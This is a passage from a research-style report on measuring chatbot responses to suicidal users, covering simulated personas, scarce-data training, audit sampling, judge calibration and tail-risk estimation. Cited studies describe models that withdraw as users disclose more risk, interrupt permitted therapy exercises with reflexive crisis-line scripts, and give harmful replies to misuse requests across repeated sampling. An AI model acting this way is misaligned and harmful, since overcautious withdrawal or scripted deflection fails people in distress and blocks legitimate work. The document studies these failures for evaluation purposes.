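The argument applies to estimates of failure rates. It is much weaker when the aim is to find failures, since one plausible message is enough to show that a chatbot can respond badly. For that purpose, SIM-VAIL's realism ratings of individual messages are the right kind of evidence, and it doesn't matter that nobody knows how many real users resemble its profiles.

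Researchers can also simulate people whom no other method reaches in useful numbers, such as someone who is both manic and suicidal, or a suicidal speaker of a minority language. A random sample of chats might include no one like this. Researchers can also let a simulated conversation go badly wrong without endangering anyone. However, a simulation covers a group only if its personas include that group. VERA-MH's first ten personas include no one under 18, and Bentley and colleagues call adding minors a high priority.

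Simulated users are also useful for comparing chatbots, because every chatbot faces the same personas. If the personas are too open about being suicidal, every chatbot's measured failure rate will be too low. The ranking may still be right, but it can also reverse. Suppose chatbot A fails 2% of users who are open and 50% of those who only hint, while chatbot B fails 10% and 20%. If one simulated user in ten hints, A looks better, with a failure rate of 6.8% against 11%. If half of real users hint, B is much better, with 15% against 26%.

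In SIM-VAIL, similarly, how much worse one chatbot was than another depended on the user's vulnerability. The pairing is also looser than with a script, because only the persona is the same for both chatbots and the conversations diverge after the first reply.

One remedy is to estimate each group's failure rate from simulations and its size from real data. In the invented example, an evaluator who knew that half of suicidal users hint could weight the simulated rates of 5% and 35% equally and get the correct 20%. This method works only if the simulated hints resemble real ones. It also requires a study like Sona's, with questionnaires and transcripts from the same people, to estimate how many suicidal users hint and how many say nothing.

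### Borrowing from real people

Simulations can also include more of what people actually write. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* summarises a study in which researchers sent disclosures supplied by therapists, one after another, to OLMo-2-32B, an open model. As the signs of suicide risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the user to go on talking, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. Its response also depended on which risk factor the user mentioned. Sentio, which trains therapists, notes that such withdrawal is much harder to see than a reply that makes headlines.

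The therapists' experience makes the disclosures more credible, but the test covered only 5 of the 5,040 orders in which the risk factors could come up, too few for every factor to appear at every point in the conversation. If the more alarming factors happened to come late in those five orders, part of the withdrawal could be a reaction to them and not to the number of disclosures. Testing a few hundred random orders would settle this with little extra work, because the therapists' material already exists. More runs would not show whether patients would disclose things in any of those orders.

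*AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, builds each simulated user from one real person's Reddit posts, so that the model copies that person's vocabulary, style and concerns. The researchers used posts because they had no chatbot conversations from the same people. With suicidal users, this method would preserve some of the variety that ten personas lose. But the simulated users would write as people do on a public forum, so their messages would have the same drawbacks as forum posts used as test messages.

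Transluce used anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more like real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the patterns after scanning their users' chats over a set period. Transluce also worked with Google. Axios reports that the companies did not hand over the conversations themselves. Using patterns from real conversations is the most direct attempt so far to answer the criticism that simulations contain no new knowledge.

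Companies' summaries of patterns in crisis conversations, such as the share of users who ask for help with a task before mentioning their distress or how long users usually take to mention it, could correct the mix of users in a simulation. They are less useful for the wording, because a model still has to invent the messages. A company can also summarise only the crisis conversations it has recognised. If its classifier misses people who only hint at their distress, simulated users based on its summaries will hint too rarely, and the test will reward chatbots for recognising the users whom companies can already detect.

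### Testing the simulated users

Researchers could find out whether a simulation adds knowledge or only repeats its authors' assumptions. These measurements would give different results in the two cases:

| Measurement | If the simulated users are realistic | If they repeat their authors' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read whole conversations, real and simulated, without knowing which is which | They do little better than guessing | They pick out the simulated ones |
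| Researchers count how many users hint, when they first disclose and how they react to a referral | Real and simulated users are similar | Simulated users disclose sooner or all react alike |
| New writers, including people who have been suicidal, add personas | Failure rates stay within the error bars | Failure rates move well outside them |
| A different model plays the same personas | The ranking of the chatbots holds | The ranking changes |
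| The same chatbot versions talk to real users | Simulated failure rates predict the real ones | The two are only weakly related |

Bentley and colleagues had three models play the same personas, and clinicians' average rating for realistic communication ranged from 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 3.2 for Gemini 3. They write that nobody yet knows whether VERA-MH's results apply to real users, and they suggest comparing scores on real and simulated conversations as a next step.

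The last measurement in the table matters most because it tests the conclusion people want to draw. The only existing result of this kind is discouraging. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol's decline with simulated users but not with real ones, though it was comparing difficult simulated conversations with ordinary traffic.

A fairer test would compare failure rates in crisis conversations only. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 14% and 20% in the invented example, an evaluator would need about 350 real crisis conversations from different people, no matter how many simulated ones were available. At Ash's base rate of 1%, finding that many would mean reading about 35,000 random conversations. A company could collect 350 much faster from the chats its classifier flags, but that sample would leave out many of the guarded users whom models simulate poorly.

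## What scarce examples do to models and detectors

The shortage of crisis conversations affects the models as well as the tests. Chatbots and detectors learn from examples, and a model trained on few examples of suicidal users, or only one kind, may serve those users worse than everyone else. For years, researchers have studied how training on few examples affects models, mostly using photographs and X-rays. For chatbots, the kind of example probably matters more than the number, but the evidence for that is less direct.

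### How a small group gets lost in an average

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, which is a weighted sum over groups:

average loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Here p is a group's share of the examples and L is its average loss. Suppose suicidal users make up 0.15% of the examples. (The share in a real chatbot's training data may be quite different, because developers choose much of that data.) Cutting the loss for suicidal users from 2 to 1 then lowers the overall average by 0.0015, about as much as cutting the loss for everyone else from 0.5 to 0.4985. Models also learn from small batches of examples, and about 68% of random batches of 256 would include no suicidal users.

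A large network can still fit every training example, including the rare ones, but it may do badly on new examples of the rare kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks on three tasks in which the smallest group made up 0.7% to 1.2% of the examples. In one task, the network had to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. In the group where it did worst, the network was right on 99.9% of training photographs but only 41.1% of new ones. Its average accuracy on new photographs was 94.8%.

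### Giving the group more weight

The simplest remedies are reweighting, which multiplies the loss on examples from the small group, and oversampling, which shows them to the model more often. To give a 0.15% group half of the total weight, each of its examples has to count about 666 times as much as one from outside the group. With 15 suicidal users among 10,000, oversampling to the same half share would show the model each of the 15 about 333 times in every 10,000 draws. Like repeated answers to one test question, these repetitions add no new cases, and the model may simply memorise the 15.

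Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. On its own, this didn't help with the celebrity photographs, because a network that has memorised everything has almost no loss left in any group. It worked once Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation, a penalty that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly:

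| Training method | Worst group, training photographs | Worst group, new photographs | All new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

The third row shows the neglect that the formula predicts. A network that can't fit all the data fits the rare group poorly, and its average goes up slightly.

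Reweighting was less dependable than group DRO. It did nearly as well on the two photograph tasks, but on a language task its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### When the group labels are wrong or missing

All of these methods require labels showing which examples belong to the group. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) deliberately mislabelled some group memberships and found that the benefits of group DRO and resampling shrank once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. Both methods still beat ordinary training, but the disadvantaged examples made up 12.5% of the training data. If only 15 of 10,000 users were suicidal, a 10% error rate would put about 1,000 other people in the suicidal group. Only 12% of the alarms from the invented detector described earlier were correct,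 so a developer who gave extra weight to everything it flags would put 88% of that weight on people who aren't suicidal.

Correcting a model for the wrong groups can be worse than doing nothing. Alloula and colleagues built datasets in which a model did worse for one group because another feature was unevenly spread between the groups. Correcting for those groups made the overall results worse in 10 of 16 experiments. The datasets imitate a real case in which a chest X-ray model did better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help, because the model was relying on chest drains and wires, which were not equally common in men and women. Similarly, if a suicide detector missed more men than women because men hinted more often, adding more men who state their thoughts openly would probably not help much.

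Sometimes nobody knows that the group exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects a collapsed lung on X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who are in more danger because they are untreated. Since 80% of the cases in the test had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. A suicide detector trained on people who had already asked for help could have the same weakness, although a study of X-rays can't establish that it does.

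### What later comparisons found

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of such methods. It tested 20 of them on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. How much the methods helped depended on why the group did badly. The table shows the effect of rebalancing the classifier, the last part of the network, which makes a decision from the features the rest has extracted. The examples about suicide are invented.

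| Problem in the training data | What it could mean for a suicide detector | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One class is rare | Few suicidal messages of any kind | +11.9 |
| A misleading cue goes with the class | Suicidal messages nearly always contain certain words | +8.1 |
| One kind of example is rare | Few messages from older people, suicidal or not | 0.0 |
| One kind of example is absent | No messages in a private code | −0.4 |

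The last row is expected, because weights can't add information about people who aren't in the data. That row probably matters most for suicidal users who never state their thoughts openly.

Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how developers choose among trained models. Choosing the model with the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that averaged 15 percentage points below that of the best available choice. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class reduced that gap to 1.8 points, and this method is useful because it requires class labels but no group labels. However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which for a rare class usually means more false alarms.

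Part of the reported advantage of special methods may come from comparing them with weak baselines. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.7% for ordinary training and 74.7% for group DRO. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports 75.6% for ordinary training of a stronger base model. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large study that found reweighting no better than ordinary training on most real datasets and attributed the earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. More recent gains are modest. The method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) improves on the best earlier method that uses the same group labels by an average of one percentage point.

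The smallest group in CheXpert is only 0.3% of the training set but still contains 506 X-rays. Suicide datasets can be far smaller. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) ran 31 planned comparisons of standard techniques on 1,635 posts by 153 authors. One category had eight positive examples. Finding one more of the eight raises sensitivity for that category by 12.5 percentage points, so a single post can make a technique look much better or worse. The paper concludes that on data like this, designers should use knowledge of the task to remove modelling choices instead of adding more.

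### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Language models learn from a great deal of text about suicide before they are trained to answer users, including novels, news reports and forum posts, so a shortage of examples may not be their main problem. But few of those texts are private conversations in which someone gradually reveals suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.

Results from a crisis helpline suggest that training on relevant examples can greatly improve a model's detection of suicide risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested a large Arabic language model on real calls. Without further training, the model found none of the high-risk calls. Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled calls, raised its macro-F1 from 41 to 81. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes. After fine-tuning,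 a general-purpose model working from English translations found 88.9% of the high-risk calls.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 calls, at most 45 of them high-risk. If 45 were high-risk, the 95% confidence interval for that 88.9% would run from about 76% to 96%. Even so, the Arabic model's improvement is too large to be chance. But the study compares some training with none, so it can't show whether 50 labelled calls would have worked as well as 500, or forum posts as well as calls.

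Moving a detector from one dataset to another is hard partly because the labels mean different things. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) points out that some well-known collections label a user's risk from a whole history of posts, while a moderation tool scores one message at a time. Other collections grade how harmful a text would be to its readers rather than how much danger its author is in. A detector can therefore reproduce its training labels accurately and still be wrong by the standard of another dataset.

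The alarm threshold may not carry over either. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) studied a heart condition present in about 0.2% of recordings, close to the base rate used here for suicidal users. A model trained on one collection of recordings lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on another, after accounting for the condition's frequency in each. A model trained on the second collection gained a little when tested on the first. The same raw score also meant different things in the two collections, so a hospital that copied the threshold would get a different rate of false alarms. A company that sets its threshold on forum posts and applies it to chats could have the same problem, and with few confirmed cases it would be slow to notice.

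*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) compared detectors on explicit Reddit posts and on DeepSuiMind, a dataset of hints. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, had an F1 of 97.4% on the posts and 93.9% on the hints. With one prompt, GPT-5 found nearly every suicidal case, but its F1 on Reddit was 70.9%, which implies that only about 55% of its alarms were correct. BERT's small drop may understate how hard real hints are to detect, because a language model wrote all of the hints in the dataset, and one model's style may be easier to recognise than the hints of many different people.

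### Hints and synthetic text

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) created the DeepSuiMind dataset because most existing data came from public forums where people ask for help openly. GPT-4 wrote about 1,200 messages. Each was built from an association between the self or others and life or death, a distorted pattern of thought such as overgeneralising, and a source of stress such as debt. For comparison, the researchers took 309 explicit posts from r/SuicideWatch.

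Eight chatbots replied to each message, first with a neutral instruction and then with a hint that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult. GPT-4 counted a reply as appropriate only if it met five conditions, one of which was that it clearly encouraged the user to seek professional or social support. These are the shares of appropriate replies for five of the models:

| Model | Implicit messages | Implicit, with the hint | Explicit posts |
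|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.7% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 61.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 56.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.7% | 48.8% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.6% | 34.3% | 65.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to recognise the hints, because they do better once something alerts them. That is plausible, but an instruction to respond carefully could also make a model recommend help without recognising the hints any better. The comparison between implicit and explicit messages is weaker still, because one set is synthetic and the other comes from real people. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows no gap between the two sets. These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

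DeepSuiMind also shares a weakness with a test made up only of acute cases, because a chatbot that answered all sadness with kind words and a referral could score very well on either.

Developers can also use synthetic text for training. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman that used language models to write examples for suicide detectors. They consider such work helpful where data is scarce but say it focuses mainly on explicit signals. If a developer adds 1,500 synthetic messages to 15 real ones, a language model has written 99% of the detector's examples of suicidal users. The synthetic messages add variety in topics and wording, but as with simulated users, the model's mistakes carry over to the detector.

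Synthetic text can resemble real text but differ from it in clinically important ways. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier comparison of real and synthetic therapy sessions. The two sets had almost the same readability score (89.2 and 88.1), but they differed significantly in features such as how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress. A developer who judged the synthetic sessions by their language alone would have missed these differences. The better check is to train one detector on real cases and another on the same real cases plus synthetic ones, then test both on real cases that neither has seen.

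### What a risk label and a protocol change

Goel and colleagues tested whether telling a chatbot about the risk improves its reply. They gave eight models the Reddit and X posts described earlier under four conditions: alone, with labels of their suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, and with both. An LLM judge checked each reply against 29 possible faults, such as inattention or inaccurate information.

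When the models received only the post, between 18% and 64% of their replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. Adding the labels significantly raised this share for four of the eight models and significantly lowered it for none. With the labels, Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected in 1.2% of its replies instead of 12.9%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. When Gemma 3 27B received labels with the X posts, it overlooked the disclosure less often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable resources and unsuitable advice to escalate.

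The protocol reduced faults significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in all 24 when the models also had the labels. With both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts had a fault. Some of that improvement may come from overlap between the protocol and the judge's checklist, since both favor replies that address the disclosure and offer suitable support. In the open models whose internals the researchers examined, refusals of suicidal disclosures seemed to use the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests, but suppressing it didn't reliably make the replies safer.

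Goel and colleagues changed the models' instructions but not their training, so their experiment can't show what scarce training data does. But it makes inability a less likely explanation for the models' poor replies. If a page of guidance is enough to produce mostly acceptable replies, the models had already learned how to write them but didn't do so reliably without being told, at least in answer to a single, explicit post.

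### Overcorrection

A model trained on a few explicit crisis examples might learn too simple a rule. If every example that mentions suicide ends with a helpline number, the easiest pattern to learn is that certain words call for the number. Sagawa and colleagues had a similar problem in their language task, where words such as "never" often appeared in contradictory sentences and models learned to treat them as a sign of contradiction. A chatbot that learned the helpline rule would give the number to a grieving relative or a novelist who used the expected words, and might offer nothing useful to a suicidal person who avoided them. If the examples taught it to refuse instead, it might withdraw from anyone in distress.

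Suhas and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of such replies. They gave four models 250 synthetic moments from prolonged exposure therapy, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder recount a traumatic memory in detail. Distress is expected during the treatment, and therapists normally avoid interrupting it with reassurance. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies. LLM judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise, including 139 from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

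Those are errors for a chatbot acting as the therapist. A general-purpose chatbot can't assume that someone describing an assault is doing a supervised exercise, and that person may need reassurance.

There is much less evidence about suicidal patients, because only 6 of the 250 scenarios involved imminent risk. Sonnet's replies to those six scored 0.72 for appropriateness in one of the paper's tables and 0.33 in another. The judges' appropriateness scores also differed, averaging 0.52 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.90 from GPT-5.4 across all scenarios, and no clinician rated the replies.

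In a second test, the models helped people challenge unhelpful thoughts, as in cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers added statements of distress, such as thoughts of self-injury, to 29 exercises. Judges flagged safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's results, up from 0.7% without the added distress. Suhas and colleagues count this as interference with the exercise. But the person has just mentioned wanting to hurt themselves, and other researchers would fault a chatbot that didn't ask about it. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate, from 92% to 71%, is harder to defend.

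The title attributes the models' behavior to safety training, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. This is an inference, because all four models had some such training and the study didn't test any of them without it. The results also varied a lot between models. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini often interrupted the trauma exercise but handled the added distress in the second test almost perfectly, so safety training doesn't seem to have a single effect.

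### From scarcity to behaviour

The links between scarce data and a chatbot's behaviour have very different support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Small groups do worse on new data after ordinary training | Experiments with image and text classifiers |
| Extra weight helps a rare class but not a group missing from the data | Experiments with classifiers |
| Training on real crisis calls improves detection | One experiment with helpline calls |
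| Chatbots respond worse to hints than to open statements | Measured in most of eight older models, but the hints were synthetic |
| That gap exists because hints are scarce in training data | Inferred |
| A clinical protocol in the prompt improves replies | Experiment with eight models |
| Too few or too uniform crisis examples cause helpline scripts or withdrawal | Inferred |

An experiment on the two inferred links would have to vary only the training data. A developer could train one copy of a model with 100 explicit crisis examples, a second with 1,000 explicit examples, and a third with 100 examples that mix explicit statements, hints and ordinary sadness. Each copy would then answer new messages of all three kinds, written by real people. If the number of examples is the main problem, the copy trained with 1,000 explicit examples should do best, even on hints. If the kind of example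 matters more, the copy trained with mixed examples should do better on hints and send fewer helpline scripts to people who are only sad.

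## Sampling designs and data sharing for rare, high-stakes groups

A team of clinicians can read a few thousand conversations, and a popular chatbot produces that many within minutes. What the team learns about suicidal users therefore depends heavily on which conversations it reads and how it counts them. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long had designs for studying rare groups, and most of these designs also work for chat logs. The numbers below are invented unless a source is named.

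### A two-stage audit

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and an automated screen flags 5,000 of them as possible crises. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged ones. They confirm 300 crises among the flagged conversations they read.

They read one flagged conversation in five, so each stands for five and the 300 confirmed cases represent about 1,500. Each unflagged conversation stands for 497.5. In general, if the reviewers had a chance πᵢ of reading conversation i, then

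estimated number of crisis conversations = sum of 1/πᵢ over the confirmed cases

The estimate of the screen's sensitivity depends on how many missed cases turn up among the 2,000 unflagged conversations:

| Missed cases found | Estimated missed cases | Estimated sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 498 | 75% | 39% |
| 2 | 995 | 60% | 32% |

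(The last column treats the 1,500 as exact. The first row is the rule of three again, with 3/2,000 of 995,000 conversations.)

If the screen had missed 500 cases, the reviewers would have a 37% chance of finding none and a 37% chance of finding exactly one, so two equally careful teams could easily report sensitivities of 100% and 75% for the same screen.

A single conversation can also greatly change the chatbot's estimated failure rate. Suppose the chatbot failed in 15 of the 300 flagged cases, and those 15 represent 75 failures. If the reviewers find one missed case, the estimated failure rate is about 4% if the chatbot handled that case well and 29% if it handled it badly. A reviewer who mistakes a song lyric for a disclosure would add nearly 500 nonexistent crisis conversations to the estimate, so several people should independently read any apparent crisis found among the unflagged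 conversations.

### Choosing unflagged conversations by risk score

Most screens give every conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Reviewers can also use the scores below the threshold to choose which unflagged conversations to read. They could read 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations (weight 20) and 1,000 of the other 975,000 (weight 975), instead of 2,000 drawn at random from all of them.

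Whether this helps depends on where the missed cases are. The table assumes 500 of them and gives the standard error of the estimated number:

| Where the 500 missed cases are | 2,000 at random | 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 20,000 high-scoring conversations | 500 | 100 |
| 400 high-scoring, 100 elsewhere | 500 | 325 |
| Spread evenly over all unflagged conversations | 500 | 690 |

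In the middle row, reviewers would find about 20 missed cases instead of one, enough to also get some idea of how the chatbot handled them. In the last row, the score is useless and the design backfires. Users who only hint at suicide may well be in that row, because the screen is unlikely to give them a high score. Finding them requires a different source of information, such as a questionnaire.

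### Enrichment and case-control studies

Suppose 10,000 users fill in a questionnaire, and 500 report suicidal thoughts. An evaluator has time to read the chats of 500 people. A random sample of 500 would include about 25 suicidal users. If the chatbot failed none of them, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate for suicidal users would be 11%. With enrichment, the evaluator reads the chats of 250 suicidal users and 250 others. If the chatbot failed none of those 250 suicidal users, the bound would be 1.2%.

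The failure rate among suicidal users doesn't need correcting for this oversampling, but an average over all users does. The corrected average gives each suicidal user a weight of 2 (500/250) and each other user a weight of 38 (9,500/250). As in training, weights can't make up for people missing from the data. For example, if an evaluator enriches the sample by searching for the word "suicide", the search will miss suicidal users who avoid it.

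Enrichment can also start from the outcome. In a case-control study, researchers find suicidal users who attempted suicide (the cases) and others who did not (the controls), then compare their earlier chats. Suppose 30 of 100 cases and 60 of 400 controls had received a reply that discouraged them from telling anyone. The odds ratio is

(30/70) / (60/340) = 2.4

with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.0. To see 100 people attempt suicide by following users forward, researchers would need about 600 adults with serious suicidal thoughts for a year, or about 11,000 adults in general.

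The design doesn't show how common attempts are, because the researchers chose the ratio of cases to controls. It also has the problem that people who are more unwell have longer conversations and so receive more bad replies. Researchers can match cases and controls on symptom severity and chat length. But if bad replies make people worse and keep them talking, matching on length will hide part of the harm.

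### Partial pooling across products

Six crisis conversations from one product are weak evidence, but an evaluator may have six from each of twenty products. Partial pooling estimates each product's failure rate partly from its own cases and partly from the average of all products. In a simple version, the evaluator adds k imaginary cases with the average failure rate to each product's record:

estimate = (failures + k × average rate) / (cases + k)

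The value of k comes from the data, and it is larger when the products resemble each other more. With an average failure rate of 10% and k = 20:

| Product | Failures | Own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0% | 6.7% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 50% | 23.3% |
| C | 150 of 300 | 50% | 47.5% |

Pooling lowers the 95% upper bound for product A from 25.9% to about 15%. It hardly changes the bound for product C, which has enough cases of its own.

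The method assumes that the products are exchangeable, meaning that the evaluator had no reason before seeing the results to expect one to be safer than another. Suppose B is a companion app and the others are general-purpose assistants. Companion apps did far worse than most general assistants in the tests with simulated users in Singapore, so the evaluator would have good reason to expect a high rate for B, and pooling would make a dangerous product look half as bad as it is. An evaluator should pool only similar products and report each product's own record next to the pooled estimate. With three or four products, k is also little more than a guess.

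### Stretching a few human labels

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies, and clinicians can label a small sample to correct it. The Rogan–Gladen formula does this through the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error directly. In the version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

corrected rate = judge's rate − (judge's rate in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

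Suppose a judge scores the replies in 2,000 crisis conversations and flags 8% as failures. Clinicians label another 100 conversations, chosen in the same way. The judge flags eight failures among these and the clinicians find 12, since the judge missed five and wrongly flagged one. The corrected rate is 8% − (8% − 12%) = 12%, with a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. The clinicians' 100 labels alone would also give 12%, but with a margin of 6.4 points. Using the judge's scores reduces the margin about as much as 70 more clinician labels would.

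The gain disappears when labels are very scarce. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can then do worse than ignoring the judge, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items. For a claim about suicidal users, those 15 have to be crisis conversations. A random sample of 15 conversations from a product with Ash's 1% base rate would include no crisis conversations 86% of the time.

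The labelled sample for prediction-powered inference must have the same mix of good and bad replies as the full data, or the evaluator has to reweight it. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the mix differs, so an evaluator can include extra failures in the labelled sample. They recommend starting with about ten good and ten bad replies, then adding more of whichever kind narrows the confidence interval most. When failures are rare, those are mostly good replies, because a small error in estimated specificity can greatly distort the estimated failure rate.

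This still requires the judge to err at the same rates in both samples. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes another calibration method but warns that the method may not protect groups absent from the calibration data.

### Monitoring after each update

A model update makes the earlier failure rate out of date, and sometimes the judge's calibration too. Suppose a judge catches 80% of an old model's failures and never raises a false alarm. If the old model fails 10% of suicidal users, the judge flags 8%, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct rate. The new model fails 12%, but more subtly, and the judge catches only half of those failures. It flags 6%, which the old calibration converts to 7.5%, so the developer would announce an improvement even though the model had become worse.

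This happened with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity exceeded 1 by 0.38 for one model but by only 0.09 for the other. Reusing one calibration for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. So after a model is updated, clinicians need to label a fresh sample of its replies.

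Repeated testing creates a second problem. A developer that tests twelve updates a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. Staff will also want to check each version's results daily instead of waiting for a planned total.

A sequential test lets a developer check the failure rate after every crisis conversation while limiting the risk of a false alarm. If a failure rate of 5% is tolerable and 10% is not, the developer starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each failure (0.10/0.05) and multiplies it by 0.947 after each success (0.90/0.95). An alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the chance of ever reaching that score is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. The alarm takes about 150 crisis conversations on average if the true rate is 10%, and about 30 if it is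 20%. The cases must come from different people, and the score must restart with each version. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% across a year of twelve updates, the developer would set the threshold at 240.

### Rare replies to a known message

Some failures are rare because a chatbot answers a given message well almost every time. Researchers don't need new users to study these failures, because they can send the same message as often as they like. But if a bad reply appears once in 10,000 attempts on average, researchers who send the message 500 times have about a 95% chance of never seeing one.

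Importance sampling makes the rare reply common and then corrects for having done so. Researchers take replies x from an altered model in which bad replies are more likely, and weight each one by how much less likely it is in the real model:

probability of a bad reply = average of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x is bad, 0 if not)

Here p is the real model's probability of writing x, and q is the altered model's. If the altered model replies badly one time in ten, 500 attempts give about 50 bad replies. If those replies have an average weight of 1/1,000, the real model's estimated rate of bad replies is 1 in 10,000.

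In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models and 313 undisguised harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many attempts. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts, so a single reply can be very misleading. Innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one message is a poor guide to similar messages. The method also requires the model's exact probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial chatbots.

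Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the input instead. They estimated how often random text would make three very small models produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They used more than four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With only about 65,000 runs, importance sampling did better than extrapolation from the models' internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But the random text followed simple rules that the researchers had written down, and nobody can write such rules for the messages of suicidal people.

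### Forecasting the worst message

A related method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to the messages most likely to cause a failure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability p of a bad reply to each test message, then fitted a line to the ten highest values. On the scale they used, a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

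Suppose the worst message in 100 has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in messages, the worst message in 10,000 will have a 4.6% chance and the worst in 100,000 a 13% chance.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of messages up to a thousand times the size of their evaluation, mostly using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a tenfold error is the difference between a failure that affects 50 people and one that affects 500. Each forecast also extends a line that depends on only ten messages. They also assume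 that future messages will come from the same source as the test messages, so a forecast based on prompts written by psychologists predicts only what would happen with more prompts from those psychologists.

### Why rare users are a harder problem

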